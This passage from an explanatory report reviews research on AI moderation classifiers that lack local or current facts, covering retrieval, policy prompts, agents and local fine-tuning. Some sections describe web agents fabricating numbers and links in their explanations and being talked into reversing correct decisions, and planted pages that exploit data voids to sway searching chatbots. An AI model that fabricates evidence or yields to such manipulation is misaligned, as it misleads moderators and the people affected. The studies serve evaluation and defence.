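Gemini's notes helped more, but they came from its stored knowledge, so they have the same gaps as any model working from memory. In one meme, Gemini failed to recognise the comedian Bill Cosby, named two characters from a television comedy instead, and described the meme as a harmless joke about a drink. The classifier had correctly flagged the meme without the note, but missed the allusion to drugging and sexual assault when the note was added.

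Accurate notes can also mislead the classifier. One tweet warned that becoming a "groyper", a follower of a far-right movement in the United States, ruins a person's life. The classifier passed the tweet without a note but flagged it after receiving one about the movement's hateful ideology. In other cases, a long neutral explanation made an openly violent tweet seem more like a description. Notes averaged 78 tokens (words or parts of words), while tweets averaged 17.

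In total, the notes made the classifier miss 158 hateful tweets it had previously caught and flag 187 harmless ones it had previously passed. These new errors affected 8% of the test tweets. The notes presumably corrected more errors than they caused, because F1 rose for both hateful and harmless tweets.

Context can change the correct label too. Brook and Markov cite an experiment by Menini and colleagues (2021), who showed annotators the conversation around each post. The share of posts that the annotators labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10%. If a test's labels come from people who saw only isolated posts, a better-informed classifier's correct answers may count as errors.

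### Which posts need facts

If background helps with some posts and harms others, a system could supply it only where it is needed. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel*, divide comments into three types by the information needed to judge them:

- **Shallow** comments show their intent on the surface, as when someone tells Black people to go back to the cotton fields.
- **Targeted** comments contain a clue to a particular time, place, person or event. The example is "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", an allusion to enslaved people thrown overboard.
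- **Context-dependent** comments are ambiguous without the situation, such as a remark that a woman is "brave" for wearing something.

Wang and colleagues argue that classifying targeted comments mainly requires factual knowledge, while classifying context-dependent ones requires reasoning about the situation. Retrieved facts could distract a model from the sarcasm in the remark about clothes. Their system therefore sends shallow comments to a small, fast classifier and adds a language model's explanation to targeted ones. For context-dependent comments, a language model infers the missing situation, using instructions that other models refined during training.

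They tested this division by swapping the methods. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the method with added explanations replaced the small classifier.

| Type of comment | SBIC (English) | LHd (English) | State_ToxiCN (Chinese) | ProsCons (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | −6 | −11 | −7 | −12 |
| Targeted | +18 | +21 | +5 | +6 |
| Context-dependent | +5 | +3 | +1 | +5 |

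This pattern supports the argument well. The method with explanations made detection worse where the words alone were enough and helped most where a comment referred to something specific. Inferring the situation worked even better for context-dependent comments, though the difference was negligible on ProsCons. However, the method with explanations also trains on its own most consistent predictions for the test comments, so the added knowledge may account for only part of each change.

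Sorting the comments into types is difficult. Three experienced moderators agreed only moderately well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people) between 0.62 and 0.70. The automatic sorter matched their majority verdict on 81% to 94% of comments, depending on the dataset.

GPT-4 or DeepSeek-V3 generated the explanations for targeted comments without looking anything up. That can work for an allusion to the Atlantic slave trade, which is widely written about, but it is less promising for a feud between two villages or an attack that happened yesterday.

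The third type can also depend on facts. The system wrongly passed the comment "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities", which the dataset labels as hateful because it alludes to the persecution of minorities. The same sentence would be a welcome if the owner of a summer camp sent it to a parent. A model can infer a plausible situation, but the real one depends on who wrote the sentence and to whom.

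### Learning the background in training

Another approach teaches a model the background in advance. In *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote one or two Wikipedia queries for each meme in the training data, hateful or harmless. A second step turned the results into an explanation of the text, the image and how they work together. Both steps had access to the correct label and, for hateful memes, the group attacked.

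The detector first learned to produce these explanations together with the labels, then learned to give the label alone. The final stage of training used the training-set memes it was least confident about. When the finished detector judges a new meme, it receives only the meme's image and text and a standard prompt. It doesn't search for background, so whatever it gained from Wikipedia has to be in its stored knowledge.

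This keeps the correct labels out of the test, but it also limits what the method can do about local facts. On the Hateful Memes Challenge, a standard test set, the version with 7 billion parameters was 83.5% accurate with all three stages and 80.4% without the background stage. The experiment does not show how much of this 3-point gain came from facts, because the explanations were written with the answer in view and may also have taught the model how hateful memes typically combine words and pictures.

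The order of training mattered more than whether it included background. A model trained to write the explanation and the label together, in a single stage, was 72.0% accurate, compared with 75.6% for one trained only on labels. None of these versions searches when it judges a meme, so the full system would have no more information about a massacre that took place after training than a model without the background stage.

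### New words and new events

A hate speech detector can fall behind when people invent words or give old ones new meanings, and when events change what an ordinary sentence implies. Researchers have found changes in words and their meanings easier to test.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on English Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset covering 2017 to 2022. For most models, F1 on hateful posts fell over the period while F1 on harmless posts rose. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations. For example, a model might treat "gammon" as ham after the word has become a political insult.

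A change in the mix of posts probably explains most of GPT-4o's decline. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, appears to have labelled every post harmless. The F1 of such a model on harmless posts is

F1 = 2h / (1 + h),

where h is the share of posts that are harmless. Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the sample to about 29%. With these shares, GPT-4o's own scores imply that it caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years. Its false positive rate rose only from about 31% to 36%. F1 on hateful posts fell mainly because there were more harmless posts for the model to flag by mistake.

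The second experiment in *Hatevolution* uses 341 pairs of sentences in which a new term, such as "doomscrolling", replaces an older expression with the same meaning. The rest of the sentence and the correct label stay the same. Six of the 20 models labelled the two sentences differently in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9%. Google's Perspective API, a dedicated moderation tool, did so in only 3% and had the highest macro F1.

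Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, address the same weakness with a list of 19 English words that have both harmless and derogatory senses, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet". They narrowed the list from more than 20,000 candidates, using newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. Such a list could help a detector recognise that "snowflake" may be an insult.

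It would help less with the tractor in the Knin video. The word has no second meaning a dictionary would list, and the threat comes from what happened in 1995. Adding "tractor" to a list of suspicious words would mostly flag posts by farmers.

An event can also quickly change whether a sentence should be flagged. Suppose that 1,000 posts a week in one city contain "Meet at the bridge tonight", and that five of them are calls to attack someone. Then a killing at the bridge sets off reprisals, and the next week there are 400 calls to attack and the same 995 harmless posts. The share of harmful posts rises from 0.5% to 29%. If missing a call to attack is four times as bad as blocking a harmless post, the threshold for flagging is 20%, so the sentence should be passed in the first week and flagged in the second. A classifier that has only the text and was trained before the killing would give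 the sentence the same low score in both weeks.

*Hatevolution* could not have detected this kind of failure in GPT-4o, because the model's knowledge cutoff, October 2023, is later than all the Reddit posts. The paper's sentence pairs are also designed to keep the situation constant. A direct test of how events affect detection would keep the wording constant and compare posts from before and after a dated event, with labels from people who knew what had happened.

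## Does looking facts up close the gap?

A killing at a bridge or a change of polling place can alter the correct verdict overnight, and a classifier's stored knowledge can't be updated fast enough. Developers can instead supply the fact when the classifier judges a message, and they have four main ways to do so. The table applies each to the message "Voting in this district has moved to Thursday".

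| Method | Preparation | When the message arrives | What the model reads with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Staff collect past messages and label them | A search finds the most similar ones | An old message about a changed voting day, labelled unsafe |
| Facts in the policy prompt | Staff write the facts into the rules | Nothing extra happens | The whole policy, including the official voting dates |
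| Retrieved documents | Staff choose a collection of documents | A search finds the most relevant passages | A notice from the election office |
| Searching agent | Developers give the model tools such as web search | The model chooses what to look for, reads, and may search again | Whatever pages it has opened |

### Labelled examples are precedents, not facts

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of the first kind, developed by Meta researchers. An embedding model turns the user's prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system compares this list with those of several thousand stored examples and picks the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters then reads the prompt, the four examples and a short explanation of each label. It outputs a single word, and the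 probability it assigns to "unsafe" is the score.

Adding examples to the library can adapt the classifier to unfamiliar material without retraining. On a set of prompts unlike those in its training data, Class-RAG's AUPRC was only 0.229, but it rose to 0.791 after the researchers added 1,691 examples from that set and one other. This gain probably overstates what examples can do. The set's unsafe prompts came from one source and its safe ones were photo captions from another, so the added examples may have helped the model tell two styles of writing apart.

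A precedent records how someone judged a similar message, which doesn't settle whether the new one is true. Suppose the library contains a message from last year saying that voting had moved to Thursday, which a moderator labelled unsafe because it was false. This year the election office really has moved the vote to Thursday, and a new message says so. The old example is the closest match, but its label is wrong for the new message.

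An explanation stored with an example could contain the relevant fact, such as the official date. But in Class-RAG, a language model wrote the explanations from its stored knowledge, and a date in an old explanation would become outdated. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system's knowledge is limited by its base model and training data.

*RAR* (Buonocore and Parimbelli, 2025) uses stored examples more directly. Its method, Retrieval Augmented Rejection, is for chatbots that already search a document collection before answering. The developer adds decoy documents that describe harmful intentions and marks them as forbidden. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the nearest documents as usual. If enough of them are decoys, or a decoy ranks high enough, the system rejects the question before passing it to the chatbot.

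In a test on questions from ten subject areas, the method blocked 88.8% of the unsafe questions, compared with 69.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 51.5% for Llama Guard 3. But it let through only 73% of the safe questions, compared with 93% for Claude, and its F1 was lower than Claude's (0.79 against 0.82). Buonocore and Parimbelli suggest that a developer could respond to a new scam by immediately adding a decoy. That would work for a scam with distinctive wording, but a decoy describing a fake toll notice would be as close to a genuine toll bill as to a fake one, so it would block both.

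### Facts in the policy prompt

For a few important facts, the simplest method is to write them into the policy. A platform could add the date of the next election and the address of the official voting website to its rule on voter suppression. The model would then read these facts with every message, so it wouldn't depend on a search that could fail. But staff would have to know in advance which facts matter and update them when they change.

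Space limits this method. At 20 words for each of its roughly 20,000 organisations, the KnowPhish list would run to 400,000 words. By comparison, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) puts Meta's full moderation policy at about 26,000 words and the social network Bluesky's at about 3,000.

One study tested several models on 4,000 posts, giving them different amounts of Bluesky's policy. More detailed instructions raised F1 by up to 25%, and the best model reached 0.60 on a random sample of posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Only 27 of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The added text contained rules rather than local facts, but the results suggest that general models can use a few thousand extra words.

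A safeguard model may be less able to use facts supplied in its prompt. The version of Llama Guard in the test had an F1 of 0.14, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44, and giving Llama Guard the full policy did not raise it to the general model's level. A model that responds so little to new rules may respond just as little to new facts in the same prompt. The JP Morgan example supports this, since Llama Guard 2's score stayed low even after the rule named Goldman Sachs as a competitor. Models trained to follow a supplied policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, may do better, but Majumdar and colleagues did not test them.

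### Documents, agents and the steps that can fail

Retrieving documents removes the limit on space because the model receives only the passages that match the message. The PolitiFact system that DeVerna and colleagues built works this way, and it searches for every claim, whether or not the model needs the results.

A searching agent decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, as in the Wikipedia test by Coelho and colleagues and in PhishAgent. This lets it follow a lead from one page to the next, but it also gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

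To correct a verdict, a system that searches selectively has to notice that a fact is missing or outdated, find it, read it correctly, and apply it without being distracted by the rest of the text. If n, f, r and k are the shares of cases in which each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did, the share of errors it repairs is

n × f × r × k.

If looking up a fact takes four steps and a system succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it repairs only 66% of the errors. A system that looks everything up never fails to notice that it needs a fact, but it has to run a search on every message.

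### Noticing that a fact may be out of date

A model that searches only when it is uncertain can miss facts on which it is confident but outdated, as ChatGPT was about the capture of Maduro. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for a better signal of when to search in the numbers a model computes while it answers.

They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts with dated histories, such as who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. A fact counts as changed for a particular model if the correct answer at the model's cutoff differs from the correct answer now. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, h. The researchers trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to estimate from this list the probability that the fact has changed:

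p = σ(w·h + b),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. They then tested the probe on facts that it had not been trained on, using only questions about years after the model's cutoff. Otherwise the probe could have relied on the year in the question.

The measure was AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. Across six models with up to 9 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.80 to 0.93, while methods based on uncertainty, consistency or signs of a wrong answer averaged 0.49 to 0.56. Uncertainty is a poor guide because models often repeat outdated answers confidently. Of the answers naming someone who had left the post before the cutoff, 31% showed less uncertainty than the typical correct answer.

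The probe might simply have learned that football coaches change more often than company owners. To check this, Elbadry and colleagues compared it with a formula that uses no information from the model:

s = 1 − exp(−ρt),

where ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff and t is the time since the cutoff. On the 92% of questions whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff, the formula had an AUROC of 0.71 and the probe 0.91. On the rest, the formula was no better than guessing, while the probe reached 0.78. The probe therefore appears to pick up something specific to what each model learned.

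The researchers also simulated a system that could look up only 20% of the questions. It found 63% of the outdated answers when the probe chose the questions, 49% when the formula did and 45% when uncertainty was used. A random choice would find 20%. The simulation supplied the correct answer to every question the system looked up, so it tested only how well each method picked out outdated answers.

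The probe would probably do worse on local facts. Its AUROC fell from 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions in a large training collection to 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest, and a district's polling place may have even fewer mentions. The probe also detects whether a fact has changed, not whether the model knows it, so it can't be relied on to trigger a search when the model never learned a small bank's long-standing web address.

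The test questions also name the fact that the model needs, whereas a scam message may depend on a web address that the message doesn't mention. Even so, the method partly suits safeguard models, because many are about the same size as the tested models and have published weights, which give a platform access to the internal numbers.

### Finding the evidence and reading it

A search can fail even when the evidence is available. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRAGE, a set of 750 tasks in which an agent has to make a moderation or customer service decision. The information on the first page often points to the wrong decision, and the decisive evidence is on another page. The paper tests eight models on a sample of 115 tasks: 35 on reviewing Wikipedia edits, 50 on refunds and fraud in an online shop, and 30 on moderating a copy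 of a Reddit-style forum.

The investigation score is the share of required pages that the agent opened. It ranged from 27% to 51% on the shopping tasks and from 43% to 62% on the Reddit tasks. On the Wikipedia tasks, it was about 30% for almost every model, and most agents hardly looked beyond the page that loads automatically. That page can count as one of the three or four articles each task requires, so even 30% overstates how much the agents investigated.

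Sakib and colleagues then added hints containing keywords from the correct solution, such as advice to check a user's actual comments. The table gives the average change in percentage points. The reasoning score is a language model's rating of how well the agent's explanation covers the key facts.

| Tasks | Investigation | Reasoning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +3.2 | +4.6 | 0 |
| Shopping | +16.0 | +7.7 | +11.4 |
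| Reddit | +9.0 | +6.2 | +7.9 |

The agents could therefore reach more of the evidence when told where to look. A real system would not have such hints, because writing them requires knowing the answer. The gains in investigation and reasoning are also somewhat inflated, because they come from whichever of two kinds of hint worked better for each model and type of task.

On the Wikipedia tasks, better investigation did not lead to better decisions. Five of the eight models did worse with hints, and Qwen-3 32B's accuracy fell by 13 points. Sakib and colleagues suggest that the agents found contradictory evidence but could not overcome a convincing first impression, such as a well-written article edited by an established account. They did not test this directly. If it is right, it matters for local facts, because a false notice about a polling place can look convincing until someone compares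 it with the official record.

In 12.6% of 2,424 runs, the agent's explanation also contained fabricated details, such as numbers or links that appeared on none of the pages it had opened. For GPT-5.1 on the shopping tasks, the figure was 32%. These figures are approximate because they come from an automatic pattern search. A moderator who reads such an explanation could easily believe that the agent had checked the facts.

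MIRAGE is only indirect evidence about local facts. In 68 of the 115 sampled tasks, the hidden evidence is mainly the history of a customer or forum user, such as past orders or posts. That information is in a shop's own records, and knowledge about the world can't replace it. The Wikipedia tasks come closer to testing local facts because they deliberately use obscure articles that a model is unlikely to recall. A few forum tasks also come closer, including one in which a post reports a fire beside the Eiffel Tower but the attached picture shows a tower in Osaka.

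The PolitiFact experiment shows more clearly how well models use retrieved text, because the search almost always found the right summary. With the same summaries, GPT-4o mini gained 0.66 in F1, while Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters gained only 0.26. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the smaller model often failed to use an answer that was in its prompt. Shieldstral and Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety are only slightly larger than the Llama model, although they are newer and may use retrieved text better.

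### Keeping the verdict steady

Extra text can change a verdict even when it has no bearing on the case. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, measured how often this happens. They took 6,795 harmful requests and had each safeguard model judge every request twice, once alone and once with five related passages from Wikipedia. The passages were harmless and did not change what the user was asking for, so the verdict should have stayed the same. The flip rate is the share of cases in which it did not:

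flip rate = number of changed verdicts / number of cases.

The models were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and the two gpt-oss models, which the researchers prompted to act as safeguard models. When judging requests, the models changed 10.9% of their verdicts on average (range 3% to 24%), and an average of 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The researchers also had the models judge more than 54,000 chatbot replies, with and without the passages in the user's request. Here the models changed 8.4% of their verdicts on average, and 64% of a sample of 150 changes were for the worse.

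A flip rate doesn't show the net damage, because some changes correct a mistake. If a share n of the changes are for the worse, the share of harmful requests that the model misses rises by

flip rate × (2n − 1).

Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of requests when given the passages, the highest rate, and about 90% of those changes were for the worse. As a result, it missed about 19 more of every 100 harmful requests than it did without the passages.

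The number of passages mattered little, since a single one was enough to cause most of the changes. Even random passages caused many changes. Telling the models to ignore the passages lowered the flip rate in most cases, but for four of the five models, a larger share of the changes on requests were then for the worse. More reasoning reduced the larger gpt-oss model's flip rate by only about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on replies.

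When She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests, the models changed about 14% of their verdicts, but this time only a third of the changes were for the worse. Together, the two results suggest that neutral, informative text pushes these models towards "safe", whatever the request. If so, looking up a page from the election office might make a false voting notice appear more trustworthy. The experiment measured how much the added text distracted the models. It did not test this risk or the models' ability to use decisive evidence, because its passages contained nothing that should have changed a verdict.

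Class-RAG showed a bias in the opposite direction when the added text contained explicit labels. Chen and colleagues swapped all the labels in its library, marking safe examples unsafe and unsafe examples safe. The model then changed its verdict on 99.5% of the safe prompts it had judged correctly, but on only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying Llama model. A classifier with this bias might change its verdict when a record shows that a harmless-looking message is a scam, but not when a record shows that an alarming message is genuine.

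Users can also deliberately mislead an agent into reversing a correct decision. In a further MIRAGE test, Sakib and colleagues let users appeal after the agent had decided. Deceptive appeals led the GPT agent to reverse 60% of its correct decisions and the Gemini agent 52%. Accurate appeals almost never led an agent to fully correct a wrong decision. The test covered only a subset of the shopping and Reddit tasks, but this asymmetry is worrying for any system that relies on what the people it is judging tell it.

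### Places with little reliable material

A search can't find a fact that nobody has published. Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic on which a search finds little or no reliable material. Breaking news often creates a void for a few hours, until reporters and officials publish reliable information. For a village or a small credit union, the void may be permanent. People who want to spread a falsehood can exploit a void, because their page may be the only one a search finds.

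In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this risk with three chatbots that search the web. They published one page on each of 56 topics with little other information online, then asked the chatbots about those topics. The planted material appeared in 31% of the responses. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used, and asking sceptically helped only slightly.

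A chatbot can cite a page and reject its claim, so an appearance is not always an endorsement. The researchers also chose topics where a planted page had few competitors, so the 31% applies only to such data voids and doesn't measure how often users encounter them.

Audits have found very different rates of chatbots repeating real propaganda. Sadeghi summarises a March 2025 test in which leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites, in about one in three responses. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), they worked from Manchester and Bern and gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. 5% of the replies repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites.

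The choice of claims may explain much of the difference, because the earlier audit asked specifically about falsehoods that the network had spread. The two audits also imply different causes. Sadeghi describes an effort to flood the web so that models absorb the claims, whereas Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found to gaps in the available information. The two causes can combine, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, when fringe outlets repeat a story until it fills the gap and reaches the search results. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) also cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids to influence chatbots.

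Planted pages do more harm to a moderation system that holds unconfirmed notices for review than to one that passes them. Suppose a false notice about a polling place circulates in a small town with no official page online, and someone plants a page confirming it. The planted page gets the notice through a system that would otherwise have held it, but makes no difference to a system that would have passed it anyway. A planted page could also contradict a true notice, which would cause either system to block it.

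A platform can reduce the risk of retrieving a false page by searching only sources its staff have chosen, such as election offices and company registers. DeVerna and colleagues favour this approach for fact-checking. But a trusted collection has gaps too, especially for recent events, and their test didn't measure performance on breaking news. Restricting the search to official sites also excludes the local newspaper that may be the only outlet to report a change.

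### The cost of checking every message

Most messages don't depend on a local fact, but a filter that looks facts up for every message adds time and expense to all of them. Adding text to the policy causes relatively little delay. In the Bluesky test, the full policy slowed gemma4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, from about 61 posts a minute to 49, or from 1.0 to 1.2 seconds per post. Labelled examples increased the delay more than sixfold on open models and roughly tripled cost and time on commercial ones, while the best F1 was almost the same (0.59, against 0.60 for written instructions). Class-RAG limits this overhead by adding only four short examples and producing a single word.

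Even the cheaper method becomes expensive when it has to check every post on a platform. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts between March and December 2025, or about 3.7 million a day if they collected throughout those ten months. At 49 posts a minute, one copy of gemma4 can check about 70,000 posts a day, so the platform would need more than 50 copies running constantly. The commercial model gemini3.5 cost $49 for 4,000 posts with the full policy, which would come to about $45,000 a day. These figures exclude web searches. An agent costs more because it runs the model at every step, and the agents in MIRAGE could take up to 25 steps per case.

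Looking up only selected messages saves money. Suppose an ordinary check costs one unit and a lookup costs another 20. Looking up every message costs 21 units per message, while looking up one in five costs an average of 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5. If the trigger worked as well as the probe for outdated knowledge did in its own test, the platform would find 63% of the outdated answers for about a quarter of the cost. The selected messages would still have to wait for the full search. In a live chat, the platform would have to hold them back or publish them and remove the harmful ones after some people had read them.

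Saving the results helps when many messages depend on the same fact. A thousand copies of a voting notice may concern only 40 districts, so 40 lookups would cover them all. But a saved answer can become outdated. If the system checked each election office's page once an hour, it would need 24 lookups per district per day, however many messages circulated. It could still be wrong for up to an hour after a polling place moved.

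## Does training on local data close the gap?

Looking up facts for each incoming message takes time and money. Local fine-tuning, which means further training a model on examples from one country or region, moves that time and expense to an earlier stage. The finished classifier runs as fast as before and avoids the errors that failed searches or irrelevant retrieved text could cause. Fine-tuning helps with missing facts only if the model learns those facts during training. It may instead learn the local vocabulary, or get better at recognizing what local people object to.

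### What fine-tuning changes in a model

A developer starts with pairs of a text x and a label y, such as "unsafe". For each pair, training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss

loss = −ln p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose x is "Voting in this district has moved to Thursday", and an annotator labelled it unsafe because the vote was on Tuesday. If the model gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.6. Training might raise the probability to 0.8, which cuts the loss to 0.2, and similar messages will then get higher scores too. But neither the message nor the label contains the true date. The model learns to be suspicious of messages about moved votes, including true ones.

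Labelled examples can teach a model a fact if they repeat it often enough. A developer could generate hundreds of messages that claim to come from one bank, and label them safe if they contain the bank's real web address and unsafe if they contain any other. The model might then memorise the address. However, the developer needs the real address to write the examples, and a system that has the address can check messages against it without this training.

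Continued pretraining adds knowledge more directly. The model learns to predict every word of local news and websites, so it trains on sentences that state local facts. The research programme AI Singapore did this with large amounts of Southeast Asian text for its SEA-LION models. Most local safeguard models are trained only on labelled examples.

### How existing models do on Southeast Asian cases

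Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, built a test for seven countries with the help of 50 native speakers. It has three parts:

- **General:** 600 items from English safety tests. Native speakers corrected machine translations of them.
- **In the wild:** safe and harmful prompts that native speakers wrote about local festivals, landmarks, laws and other topics, 1,338 in all.
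- **Content generation:** requests based on lists of things not to do in each country, such as an article that encourages people to do one of them. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and four annotators labelled each prompt and reply as safe, sensitive or harmful.

Each item in a regional language also has an English version, which helps separate the effect of language from the other gaps. On average, existing models scored 5 to 6 points lower in the regional languages than in English (AUPRC multiplied by 100). Local names alone caused little trouble. On the in-the-wild prompts, Llama Guard 3 scored 97 in English and 96 in the regional languages.

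Even in English, models scored an average of 36 points lower on the content-generation prompts, which cover things not to do, than on the general prompts. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this to a poor grasp of local norms and taboos, but 58% of the general prompts are harmful, compared with only 22% of the content-generation prompts. Because of that difference alone, a classifier that guessed at random would score about 36 points lower. The results for replies are better evidence of a poor grasp of local norms, because scores still fell by 21 points even though the harmful shares are similar (42% and 39%).

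Some of the remaining errors are on questions with no factual answer. For example, annotators disagreed about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. The "sensitive" label covers such cases and applies to about half of the content-generation prompts. The scoring counts sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive replies as harmful, so a model can lose points on a question on which informed local people disagree.

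Tasawong and colleagues also told three general models to consider the country's norms. On prompts in regional languages, SEA-LION gained 7.3 points, while Llama 3.3 lost 2.7 and GPT-4o lost 1.5. The researchers conclude that such an instruction works only if a model has already learned about the region in pretraining. This is plausible, but they did not test the instruction on the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 did about as well as SEA-LION on these prompts, so it might have gained as much with it.

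### SEA-Guard and its machine-written examples

Few native speakers are available to write training data, so Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, had language models write it. The process has six steps:

1. A program picks a country, one of 53 topics, a type of request and a target label, favouring combinations that are still rare.
2. A language model expands these into detailed writing guidelines.
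3. SEA-LION writes a prompt in English and the local language, in the voice of a persona such as a foreign visitor or a local teenager. A further step paraphrases it.
4. A language model labels the prompt. Filters remove it if the label differs from the target or the content does not fit the country.
5. Four language models reply to the remaining prompts, and a language model labels the replies.
6. A simple classifier that only counts words looks for examples it can label with confidence. The researchers remove these so that the final model can't rely on obvious keywords.

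This leaves 870,000 examples per language. To label an item, the model judges it ten times on a five-step scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The average is

h(x) = Σ s × P(s | x),

where s is a step on the scale and P(s | x) is the share of the ten judgements that chose it. An item with h above 0.66 counts as harmful and one below 0.33 as safe. If four judgements are 0.5, three are 0.75 and three are 1, then h is 0.725 and the label is "harmful".

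Averaging reduces the randomness in a model's judgements, but it can't correct an error that the model makes every time. If the model has stored the wrong voting day, it may call a false notice safe in all ten judgements, giving h = 0, which would look like complete certainty. If the models that write and label the data lack a fact, the data will include it only if a person adds it.

People checked only 3,200 of the millions of examples, so the review could measure the data's quality but not correct the whole dataset. Thirty-two native speakers reviewed 100 examples each and rated 79.51% as high quality, with correct labels and natural writing. Another 12.25% had correct labels but weaker writing, and 8.24% were poor in both. If the sample is representative, about 72,000 of the 870,000 examples in an average language are poor, although most of the poor examples found were in Burmese.

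Tasawong and colleagues trained three models on this data and tested them on SEA-SafeguardBench. The largest, with 12 billion parameters, scored 79.5 on prompts and 75.2 on replies according to the paper's text, but 80.0 and 74.3 according to its results table. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version scored 75.1 on prompts and 55.2 on replies. The improvement on replies is much smaller when measured against Qwen3Guard, which has 8 billion parameters and had already reached 72.8.

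The next table averages the English and regional scores from the two papers. SEA-LION appears as a general model with no safety fine-tuning.

| Model | Parameters | In-the-wild prompts | Content-generation prompts | Content-generation replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard | 12 billion | 99 | 61 | 74 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 96 | 54 | 55 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 97 | 59 | 61 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 98 | 51 | 73 |
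| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 90 | 39 | 57 |
| SEA-LION | 27 billion | 98 | 65 | 66 |
| SEA-LION, told to consider local norms | 27 billion | | 70 | 69 |

On the prompts about things not to do, SEA-Guard did worse than SEA-LION, the larger model that wrote its training prompts. This would be expected if the training passed on part of SEA-LION's knowledge and added none. SEA-Guard did better than SEA-LION on replies, so the training taught it something useful. It may have learned the benchmark's definition of harm, since the same research group designed the training data and the benchmark and used the same three labels in both.

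### TWGuard and real posts from Taiwan

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) collected real questions from people in Taiwan, using about 25,000 chatbot conversations and 75,000 posts on the Gossiping board of PTT, a popular Taiwanese forum. Two automatic moderation tools picked out the most suspicious questions, and at least two people then labelled them. This produced 669 unsafe prompts. The researchers added 633 more by having a language model turn harmless prompts into unsafe ones and checking the results by hand. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 prompts, of which 7.18% were unsafe.

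On 665 other prompts from the same collection, TWGuard's F1 was 0.965, compared with 0.676 for Llama Guard 3. TWGuard caught 94% of the unsafe prompts, while Llama Guard 3 caught 56%. TWGuard wrongly flagged only one of the 532 harmless prompts, while Qwen3Guard's strict setting, the strongest rival by F1, flagged 21. Chu and colleagues report this as a 94.9% reduction in the false positive rate.

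Most of the errors that TWGuard corrected involved local words and norms. About 69% of the unsafe prompts that Llama Guard 3 missed used a style of mock question from Taiwanese forums that looks like a request for gossip but often contains an insult. Others used Taiwanese Hokkien slang written in Chinese characters. Of Qwen3Guard's 21 false positives, 18 were about politics, which people in Taiwan discuss more freely than Qwen3Guard's labels seem to allow.

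Further results suggest that the model learned few facts. A version trained on only 1,078 prompts already reached an F1 of 0.956, and so few short prompts can't contain much information about Taiwan. The full version also improved from 0.538 to 0.645 on ToxicChat, a test of real chatbot conversations in English, where facts about Taiwan would be of little use. Chu and colleagues suggest that both datasets contain informal wording and ambiguous intentions.

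The third result comes from the labels themselves. When 7.18% of examples are unsafe, the average information in one label is

H = −0.0718 log₂ 0.0718 − 0.9282 log₂ 0.9282 ≈ 0.37 bits.

Together, the 16,267 labels therefore contain at most about 6,100 bits, or 760 bytes, the length of a short paragraph. The prompts contain far more text, but many are questions, and a "safe" label doesn't mean that a prompt's claims are true.

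The selection method also makes some factual errors very hard to catch. Most of the safe examples are prompts that the automatic tools scored as low in toxicity. A polite message with the wrong voting day would probably score low too, so it could enter the training data as a safe example without anyone checking the date.

### LionGuard 2 and Singapore's mixed languages

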